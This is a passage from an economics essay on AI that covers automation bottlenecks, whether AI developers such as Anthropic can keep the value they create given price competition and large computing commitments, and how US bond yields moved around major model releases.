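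Firms may also gain nothing from automating one task and a great deal from automating several together. Demand for AI could therefore stay flat while the technology steadily improves, then jump, so early sales would be a poor guide to later ones.

### Uneven agents and small gains for firms

OpenAI's own research shows that AI's abilities are still uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October its agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project needed one of each and the results were independent, the agents would finish both unaided about 20% of the time.

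The agents are improving quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they asked the agents to do, so the figures may not measure ability alone.

OpenAI's researchers also find the agents very useful despite the failures. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. When the company asked what they would sacrifice to keep the agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. They would give up a larger share of staff than of computing power, which suggests that computing power is the tighter bottleneck in their work.

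AI's productivity gains tend to be smaller across a whole firm than on a single task. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teaching and software development. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and their earnings and hours hardly changed. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies had capable agents.

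*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice a gain of 1% or 2%, but they would surely notice one of 20%.

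Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to economy-wide productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would raise output by less than 1%, and theirs would raise it by 7%. Both estimates predate today's agents and are probably too low if the agents' recent progress carries over to ordinary companies.

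### Power, chips and slow customers

Some bottlenecks are physical. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. A company can order chips much faster than a utility can build a power station and connect it. In November 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said his problem had shifted from a shortage of chips to a shortage of powered buildings to plug them into. Chips could become scarce again, since a new factory takes years to build and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced designs.

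Delays like these are expensive because chips age. Suppose a company pays 100 for chips that will earn 30 a year for five years, until better ones make them obsolete. At a discount rate of 10%, those earnings are worth 114. If the chips sit idle for the first year for lack of power but still become obsolete on the same date, the remaining four years' earnings are worth only 86. The company then loses 14 instead of gaining 14, even though the AI works and customers want it.

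Customers can be slower to change than power companies. Inventors had built automatic telephone exchanges by the 1890s, but AT&T, which ran most American telephones, began replacing its operators on a large scale only around 1920 and took decades to finish. The operators' work was tied to so much else in the business that AT&T could not simply replace them with a machine that connected calls. A hospital or an insurer that buys AI today may similarly have to change its records, contracts and rules about who approves decisions before it saves much money.

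### Could AI remove the bottlenecks one by one?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Optimists reply that a bottleneck is only a task AI can't do yet. The production function partly supports this reply. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3 and displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks, perfectly automating half the economy raises output by 35%. Automating 90% multiplies output by 2.7, automating 99% multiplies it by 7.2, and automating everything removes the limit. Most of the gain comes near the end of automation, so decades of modest growth would not prove that the bottlenecks were permanent.

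Research is the most important case, because better research could remove the other bottlenecks faster. Aghion and colleagues show that if AI replaced people in every research task, incomes could in theory become infinite in a finite time. If people remained essential to even a few research tasks, a single round of automation would raise the level of knowledge but not permanently speed up its growth. Continual automation could still speed it up permanently. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a newer model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

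There is some evidence of rapid progress on research tasks. In November METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that public models were quickly getting better at AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This is far above Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner.

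AI companies' sales don't yet look constrained either. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of 8 times in 2026. This is compatible with the theory, because although spending on a task falls as the task becomes cheaper, total spending on AI rises as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve by collecting data as they work. In that model, the spending added by new tasks outweighs the fall in spending on existing ones, and the owners of capital receive a growing share of income.

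The optimists' reply is more convincing for work done on a computer than for other work. If an AI designs a better power station, someone still has to build it, and faster research can't shorten a five-year drug trial by much. Laws can also keep people doing a task long after a machine could do it. *GATE* (2025), a model for simulating the growth effects of AI, includes several bottlenecks but leaves out regulations that could stop companies from automating certain occupations.

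### Who loses and who gains

If bottlenecks persist, the most would be lost by shareholders of AI developers and data-centre companies that have already invested for rapid growth. They can lose even if the growth eventually comes, because the hardware wears out and the debt falls due in the meantime. The companies' lenders lose only if the delay lasts long enough to cause defaults, which buyers of credit default swaps on Oracle and CoreWeave were insuring against. AI shares would also be weaker insurance for workers, although fewer workers would need it.

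Bottlenecks benefit the owners of whatever is scarce. For now that includes power stations, grid equipment and some kinds of chip, and later it might include hospitals, building firms and skills that AI lacks. But anyone investing in a scarce asset has to judge how long the shortage will last. A maker of power equipment might earn record profits for five years and then have too many factories. If investors priced its shares as though the shortage were permanent, the shares could fall even while AI succeeds.

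Companies that buy AI can also do well if it makes part of their work cheap and competitors can't easily copy the rest. Holders of long-term bonds would avoid the losses a growth boom would bring, since slow growth puts little upward pressure on real interest rates.

Bottlenecks limit AI's harms much less than its returns. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large economic gains require AI that can do the vast majority of tasks, but that an attacker needs to break only one essential link. An AI that is superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else might add a few percent to output, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system. Shareholders could therefore suffer an AI disaster years before AI earns them the profits they expect.

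## The view that AI companies will not keep the value they create

Even if bottlenecks never hold AI back, the companies that build it may earn little from it. Value capture is the share of the value a product creates that its seller keeps as profit. Suppose an AI system reviews a contract for a company that would otherwise pay a lawyer $1,000, and the computing costs $20. The system creates $980 of value. At a price of $500, the developer keeps $480 and the customer saves $500. If a rival then offers an equally good review for $30, the developer has to match that price. It now keeps $10 and the customer saves $970. The review still creates $980 of value, but the developer's profit on it has fallen by about 98%.

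### What innovators have kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits are what an innovator earns beyond the ordinary return on the money invested.

Nordhaus estimated innovators' share of the gains from innovation indirectly, using data on productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming. He reasoned that when innovation lowers production costs, prices fall by the same amount if competition passes the whole gain on to customers. If innovators keep some of the gain, prices fall by less and profits rise. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first. He judged that imitation and newer inventions then erode this share by around 20% a year, while customers continue to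 benefit from the lower price.

At a discount rate of 9%, a permanent gain of 1 a year is worth 1/0.09 today, and one that shrinks by 20% a year is worth only 1/(0.09 + 0.20). With these rates, the innovator's share of the total is

**0.07 × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 2.2%**

The estimate is rough because the 20% is a judgement and the productivity figures include gains from public research and better-educated workers, which no innovator could have charged for. It is also an average across the economy, and some companies, such as Microsoft, kept far more. If an AI developer kept half of the gain at first and its advantage eroded by 20% a year, it would keep 16% overall, or 8% if the advantage eroded by 50% a year.

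A low share need not ruin investors, because Nordhaus's figure leaves out the ordinary return on capital. Investors lose when they have paid for more than that return. Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion in the offering and had raised $141 billion before it, so investors had put in at most about $222 billion. The other $1.3 trillion or so is the value buyers placed on its future profits beyond an ordinary return.

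If Anthropic keeps 2.2% of the value it creates, that price implies innovations worth around $58 trillion to society, or roughly half of the world's annual output. This might seem reasonable to someone who expects transformative AI, but someone who expects a very good office tool has to believe that Anthropic will keep a much larger share than innovators usually do.

### Similar rivals and free models

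Developers find it hard to charge much more than their costs when customers can buy something nearly as good elsewhere. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the best and tenth-best models on a popular public leaderboard had shrunk in a year from 11.9% to 5.4%. The top two were 0.7% apart. It also found that the price of matching the model behind the original ChatGPT on a standard test had fallen from $20 per million tokens to 7 cents in about two years. (A token is a few characters of text, and developers charge for each one a model reads or writes.)

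PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) concludes that the lowest prices for AI models don't cover the cost of running them, and that private lenders are funding the difference. These prices can't last forever, but they can last long enough to badly damage a competitor.

Models with downloadable weights are another source of price competition. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model and sell access to it. Companies that host such a model compete with one another on price, and none has to recover the cost of training it. Sacra's *Anthropic* cites Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026 and which customers can use through American hosts. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi, so it can sell coding help without paying Anthropic or OpenAI for every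 request.

On the leaderboard in the Stanford report, the best closed model's lead over the best downloadable one fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lag the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the lag stays that short, a developer has about three months to charge a high price for each advance, except to customers who have other reasons to stay.

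### DeepSeek and Nvidia's $589 billion loss

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 edition of a hard American school mathematics contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output for R1, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million and used 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type weakened to comply with American export rules.

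A week later, on Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss in history. Shares in Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell by 17%, and those in the power producer Vistra fell by 28%. Apple, which had spent little on AI and stood to gain from cheap models, rose by 3%.

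Sellers feared that if a good model needed so few chips, technology companies had ordered too many. They also feared that those companies might never earn back what they had spent if a small rival could match the best models within months.

The $5.6 million figure behind the first fear was misleading because it left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Cheaper AI can also increase total spending on computing, just as more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal in the nineteenth century. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy twenty times as many tasks, they spend twice as much.

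Nvidia's shares rose by 9% the next day and were back near $140 by late February. They fell to about $94 in early April, when new American tariffs drove down the whole market, and reached a record in June. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, so investors who sold on 27 January because they expected chip demand to collapse missed a large gain.

The second fear has proved more accurate, at least about prices. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, a better model than o1, by 80%.

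| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | January 2025 | $15 | $60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| OpenAI o3 | June 2025 | $2 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | $10 | $50 |

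Opus 5.5 is far more capable than Opus 4 and costs about a quarter as much per token. But Fable 5.1 costs five times as much as Sonnet 5.5, so some customers still pay a large premium for better work. The cost of a finished job has also fallen less than the price per token, because newer models often write many more tokens per job.

A price war among AI developers benefits a chip company as long as they all have to keep buying chips to compete, so Nvidia's recovery is not evidence that the developers will keep their profits.

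### Customers who leave and suppliers who take the margin

A programmer can often move an application from one developer's model to another's by changing a few lines of code, although testing the result takes longer. Sacra finds that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them with each new release. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models had weakened relative to OpenAI's.

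Developers therefore have to keep training new models just to keep their existing customers. Anthropic sold Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 in 2026. A model that costs $1 billion to develop and earns $100 million a month above its running costs pays for itself in ten months. If a rival's release halves those earnings after five months, the model needs fifteen months, by which time its owner will probably have replaced it. The company as a whole may lose money even though each model earns more than it costs to run.

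Much of what customers pay AI companies goes to the companies' suppliers. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia kept 73 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Cordle argues in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that the big cloud companies will collect the lasting profits from growth in AI use, while developers handle more and more low-margin work.

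Cloud companies can also take a share of AI companies' sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their own customers, and more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through them, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. All three also sell it computing power, and Google competes with it directly.

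### What the accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and an amendment a week later gave investors their first detailed look at the accounts of a leading AI developer.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
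| Computing costs | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing costs per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

For comparison, revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar it earned in early 2025, so its finances have improved greatly.

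Between January and September 2026 Anthropic lost $104.0 billion in all, but that total is a poor guide to how its business is doing, because about $94.3 billion of it came from a rise in the value of shares the company owes to holders of its convertible notes. That rise took no cash out of the company, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss for the quarter mainly on the $5 billion it spent on computing power rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, and without that charge it would have made a profit of $1.4 billion.

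Anthropic has published no gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Subtracting all its computing costs leaves 52% of revenue in the second quarter and 42% in the third, but those costs include training and research, which gross margin excludes. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. It also calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, Anthropic would need $630 billion to $820 billion in 2030 at the same margins.

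The largest danger comes from Anthropic's spending commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. Sacra puts the amount due in the twelve months after September at $69.8 billion. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines seven of the computing deals, worth $630 billion, and finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount.

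Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for its aircraft whether or not it fills the seats. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion by the end of October. If revenue stayed at that level, the payments due over the year would take 87% of it. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before the share sale, so it could survive this for a while, but its shareholders would fare much worse.

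Other companies' figures are weaker. According to a leaked financial statement, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, so it spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that Cursor had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning it spent more to serve its customers than they paid it.

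### Repaying $800 billion

Companies are investing about $800 billion in data centres in 2026. The revenue needed to repay this investment depends on how long the assets last, how much of each dollar of revenue remains after running costs, and what return investors require.

Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, or $640 billion here. Suppose this equipment lasts five years, the buildings and power connections last twenty, and investors require 10% a year. The yearly payment that repays a sum *K* over *n* years at a return *r* is

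**payment = K × r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

This gives $169 billion a year for the equipment and $19 billion for the buildings, or $188 billion in total. If half of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, the data centres need about $375 billion a year in revenue to cover that total.

| Assumptions | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| Five-year equipment, 50% margin, 10% return | $375 billion |
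| Equipment lasts three years | $550 billion |
| Equipment lasts seven years | $300 billion |
| Margin of 30% | $625 billion |
| Margin of 70% | $270 billion |
| Return of 5% | $320 billion |

These are the data centres' earnings from selling computing power. If AI developers buy all of it and spend 58% of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, their customers have to pay them about $645 billion a year. Anthropic's $80 billion is an eighth of that.

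Revenue could catch up quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone would reach $645 billion in about sixteen months if it kept growing by 47% a quarter. But Sacra's estimates of that revenue rose only 23% between July and October, from $65 billion to $80 billion. At that pace, reaching $645 billion would take two and a half years, half the life of the equipment.

The calculation is too harsh because it leaves out the return that Google and Meta will earn by using many of their data centres to improve search and advertising. But it is also too lenient, because it covers only one year's investment. If companies spend $800 billion a year for five years, the data centres will need $1.9 trillion of yearly revenue by the end.

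### What might protect profits

AI developers can't easily wage a price war when none of them has spare computing power. A developer that cuts its price needs more computing power to serve the customers it wins, and buying that at short notice is expensive, as Anthropic's $5 billion bill shows. Companies that signed long contracts early can undercut latecomers and still make money. The shortage limits price wars only temporarily, because $800 billion a year of new data centres will add a great deal of supply. If computing power became cheap, the long contracts would become a burden.

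At Anthropic, rising use has so far outweighed falling prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use must have added about $6 billion. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst expects the company to stay ahead as long as use grows faster than prices fall.

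Customers also seem less eager to leave than the ease of switching would suggest. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, up from 950 in September 2025. Once a company has connected Claude to its files and written instructions for routine work, switching to a slightly cheaper rival may not be worth the trouble. But nearly every buyer was increasing its use of AI during that year, so the retention figure can't show how many would stay if their budgets were flat.

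Brand and scale matter most to cautious buyers. A bank, for example, may pay more for a supplier whose security it has already checked. A developer with more customers can also spread the cost of training over more sales. The economist Brad DeLong emphasises that business customers are loyal to agents that do useful work. He also reverses Cordle's argument by saying that other companies own the expensive hardware while Anthropic takes the margin. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, considers a $6 trillion value for Anthropic a base-case possibility if the company keeps performing well.

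Developers can also make their best models harder to imitate by restricting access to them, since rivals can learn a good deal from a public model by training on its answers. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences for safety reasons, but the restriction also has this effect. A model with few permitted users earns little directly, though its developer can still profit by using it to build better products.

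This last possibility is the best argument for high profits. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as having its AI improve the next AI, and Rijo quotes new text in the amended filing saying that such acceleration may be imminent. If the leader's models speed up its research more than rivals' models speed up theirs, a three-month lead could grow, and Nordhaus's 20% erosion would be a poor guide. But several developers are using AI in their research, and if all of them speed up equally, models will become obsolete sooner and customers will get most of the gain.

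### Railways and fibre

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845 as investors rushed to finance new lines, many of which competed for the same traffic. By 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value, but Britain had thousands of miles of track. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that by 1865, doing without railways would have cost England and Wales at least 6% of national income. In the United States, bankrupt companies owned about a quarter of railway mileage after the panic of 1893 but continued to run trains.

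The internet followed a similar course. Telecommunications companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Prices for carrying data collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Their customers, and later companies such as Netflix and YouTube, got cheap capacity that earlier investors had paid for. A few investors still became very rich. Amazon, whose shares fell by more than 90% after the boom, later became one of the most valuable companies in the world, but most of its rivals from 1999 no longer exist.

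AI investors are worse off than railway and fibre investors were in one way. Railway track and fibre last for decades, so whoever bought them cheaply from a bankrupt owner could wait for demand to arrive. If demand for AI comes five years late, most of the chips will be obsolete. The buildings and power connections will still be useful, but they are only about a fifth of the cost. On the other hand, Anthropic's customers already pay for most of the computing they use, and few of the companies that laid fibre in 1999 were in a similar position.

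## What bond yields do when new AI models are released

AI companies' shares are a poor guide to what investors think AI will do to everyone else, because it is uncertain whether those companies will keep their profits. US government bonds are a better guide, but many things affect the level of their yields, so it helps to look at how yields change when investors learn something new about AI.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi report that bond yields fell around the release of new AI models. Under the interest-rate formula, investors would demand higher yields if they thought a boom or extinction had become more likely.

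### Thirty release dates

The paper covers major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four laboratories most often near the top of a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. The releases run from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. There are 31 models but 30 dates, because GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

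Andrews and Farboodi followed bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. On average, yields on ordinary government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks after the release. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that pays out in 20 years by about 2%. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so the change was not just in expected inflation. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no consistent movement.

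Some releases disappoint people, so the economists also looked at Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They used the median forecast of when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. That forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Nearly all of the clear falls in yields came around the 17 releases where it moved earlier.

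Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to see how easily chance could produce these results. In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and measured the change in yields around them. This test assumes that labs' release dates are effectively random within a year.

The time-shift test keeps the real spacing between releases but shifts the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for laboratories reacting to each other's releases, but it assumes that yields behave similarly throughout the period. It needs a long run of later data, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

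The table shows how often chance alone would produce a change as large as the one observed, after adjusting for the number of maturities tested.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days either side | Time shift, 15 days either side | Time shift, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 that moved the forecast earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
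| 13 that moved the forecast later | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The results for all 30 releases are only moderately strong. Doubling the percentages to correct for picking the better of two windows gives 7.8% for the permutation test and 16% for the time-shift test. For the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, the corrected figures are 1.4% and 6%.

The size of the change in the forecast also seems to matter. For 20-year bonds, the rank correlation between changes in the forecast date and changes in yields was 0.59 over the shorter window, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Over the longer window it was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

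The first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), used only releases from 2023 and 2024, including DeepSeek's, and found that yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. The new version drops DeepSeek, and 17 of its 30 release dates are from 2022 or 2025. When Andrews and Farboodi added DeepSeek and Meta to the new sample, bringing it to 44 dates, the pattern was similar but statistically weaker.

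### What investors would have to believe

A fall in real yields has three possible explanations in the paper's simple model. Investors may expect slower growth, be less sure about growth, or see a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Either of these extreme outcomes would reduce the stochastic discount factor M to zero.

To separate uncertainty from the other two, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates, which are the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for loans starting in the future. For a loan that starts in ten years and lasts *n* years, the part of the forward rate that depends on AI is

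**δ + γg − ½γ²σ²n**

Here δ is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, g is expected growth, γ is risk aversion and σ is uncertainty about the permanent growth rate. The uncertainty term grows with *n* because a mistake about permanent growth compounds every year. If γ is 2 and σ rises from zero to one percentage point, the forward rate falls by 0.02 points for a one-year loan and by 0.2 points for a ten-year loan. A change in δ or g moves both rates by the same amount.

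Around the average release, forward rates fell by 0.098 points, almost the same amount whatever the length of the loan. Uncertainty about long-run growth therefore seems to explain very little of the fall. If slower growth explains all of it, investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.098/2 = 0.049 points per release. If extreme outcomes explain all of it, investors cut the yearly probability they assign to those outcomes by 0.098 points per release.

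These numbers add up to a large total. Thirty releases would have cut expected growth by 1.47 percentage points, most of America's usual 2%. Or they would have cut the yearly chance that investors saw of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points, which is possible only if that chance had started at least that high. A yearly chance of 2.93% compounds to about 45% over 20 years. A chance that high would also have added about 2.9 points to the real interest rate, yet the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

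News between releases may have pushed beliefs back the other way, in which case adding up the changes around each release overstates the total change. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. For example, the model assumes people can insure against every risk, including losing their jobs to AI.

### Using two bonds to test for extinction beliefs

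Since a change in extinction risk leaves the relative prices of assets that pay on the same date unchanged, Andrews and Farboodi could use such prices as a test:

**price of A / price of B = E[M × payoff of A, given M > 0] / E[M × payoff of B, given M > 0]**

The chance that M is above zero multiplies both prices, so it cancels out of the ratio.

Suppose an ordinary bond that pays in 20 years costs 40 and an inflation-protected one costs 60. If the chance of extinction before then rises from zero to 10%, the prices fall to 36 and 54, and their ratio is still two-thirds. If investors instead come to expect 0.1 points less inflation a year, the ordinary bond rises to about 40.8 and the ratio rises too.

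Ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones around the AI releases. The change was at least marginally significant for bonds with maturities of nine years or more, so beliefs about extinction can't be the only thing that changed.

Investors might still have lowered their estimate of extinction risk along with their inflation forecast, since only the change in the inflation forecast would have affected the ratio. The test also can't distinguish extinction from abundance. It mainly shows that investors' views about inflation changed, and doesn't explain why real yields fell.

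### How good news about growth could lower yields

Several economists think yields may have fallen because investors became more optimistic about AI. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in Maresca's model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few such assets and may expect their wages to fall, so they save more even as the whole economy grows faster.

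Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, reaches a similar result through the saving of the rich. In his model, owners of capital value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. The long-run interest rate is

**ρ/(1 + θW)**

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is how much they like having it. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 1.3%. Before that happens, however, the rate rises, because companies have to finance a great deal of new equipment.

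AI could also make the US government a safer borrower. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Lustig and his coauthors calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of federal debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points.

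If that is right, investors' expectations needed to change very little. Lustig and his co-authors find that ten-year yields fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days around 17 releases, and they calculate that an extra 0.013 percentage points of yearly growth per release would be enough to explain the fall. But *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026) assumes an effect on yields less than half as large and describes even that as highly optimistic. Congress could also use the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003, when tax cuts used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

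Fear of a survivable disaster would also lower yields. In Barro's calibration, yields fall by about seven times the increase in the yearly risk of disaster, so they would fall 0.1 percentage points if that risk rose by only about 0.014 points, or one chance in 7,000.

Each explanation makes at least one prediction that helps to distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | What should happen after news of faster AI progress |
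|---|---|
| Slower expected growth | Forecasts of total consumption fall |
| Smaller chance of extinction or abundance | All assets that pay on the same date rise in the same proportion |
| Wealth moves to owners of risky assets | People without such assets expect to spend less, although total consumption rises |
| Savings glut | Real interest rates rise during the investment boom and fall later |
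| Safer government debt | US government bonds rise relative to other safe bonds |
| Fear of a survivable disaster | Protection against a crash becomes more expensive |

After releases that brought the forecast forward, inflation-protected yields fell most at short maturities. This counts against the savings glut explanation, at least in Caballero's latest version, because his model predicts that those yields would rise. His explanation also implies that owners of AI should get richer on good news, but Nvidia's shares didn't react. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, though, so any gains to their owners wouldn't show up in the stock market. Flat share prices are less of a problem for Maresca, because investors in his model demand a much higher return on shares, which holds prices down.

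The evidence that government debt became safer is mixed. The price of insuring against a US default hardly moved, but this is weak evidence because a government that prints its own currency is more likely to let inflation erode its debts than to miss a payment. Expected long-run inflation fell after releases that moved the forecast earlier, as Lustig and his co-authors would predict. But it fell more consistently after releases that moved the forecast later, which their explanation doesn't account for.

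If government debt alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened after good news. It didn't, but lower risk at companies that benefit from AI could have hidden the effect.

Safer debt should reduce the term premium, the extra yield that investors demand for holding long bonds. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the bond investor PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to a lower term premium. PIMCO thinks much of the rest may come from workers saving more because they fear for their jobs. Andrews and Farboodi's finding that uncertainty played little part doesn't rule this out, because they measured uncertainty about the growth of the whole economy. A worker can be confident about that growth and still worry about being laid off.

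Christensen and Rudebusch removed term premiums from their four estimates of the natural interest rate, and all four still fell around AI releases, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over about three years. Safer debt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### Open and closed models

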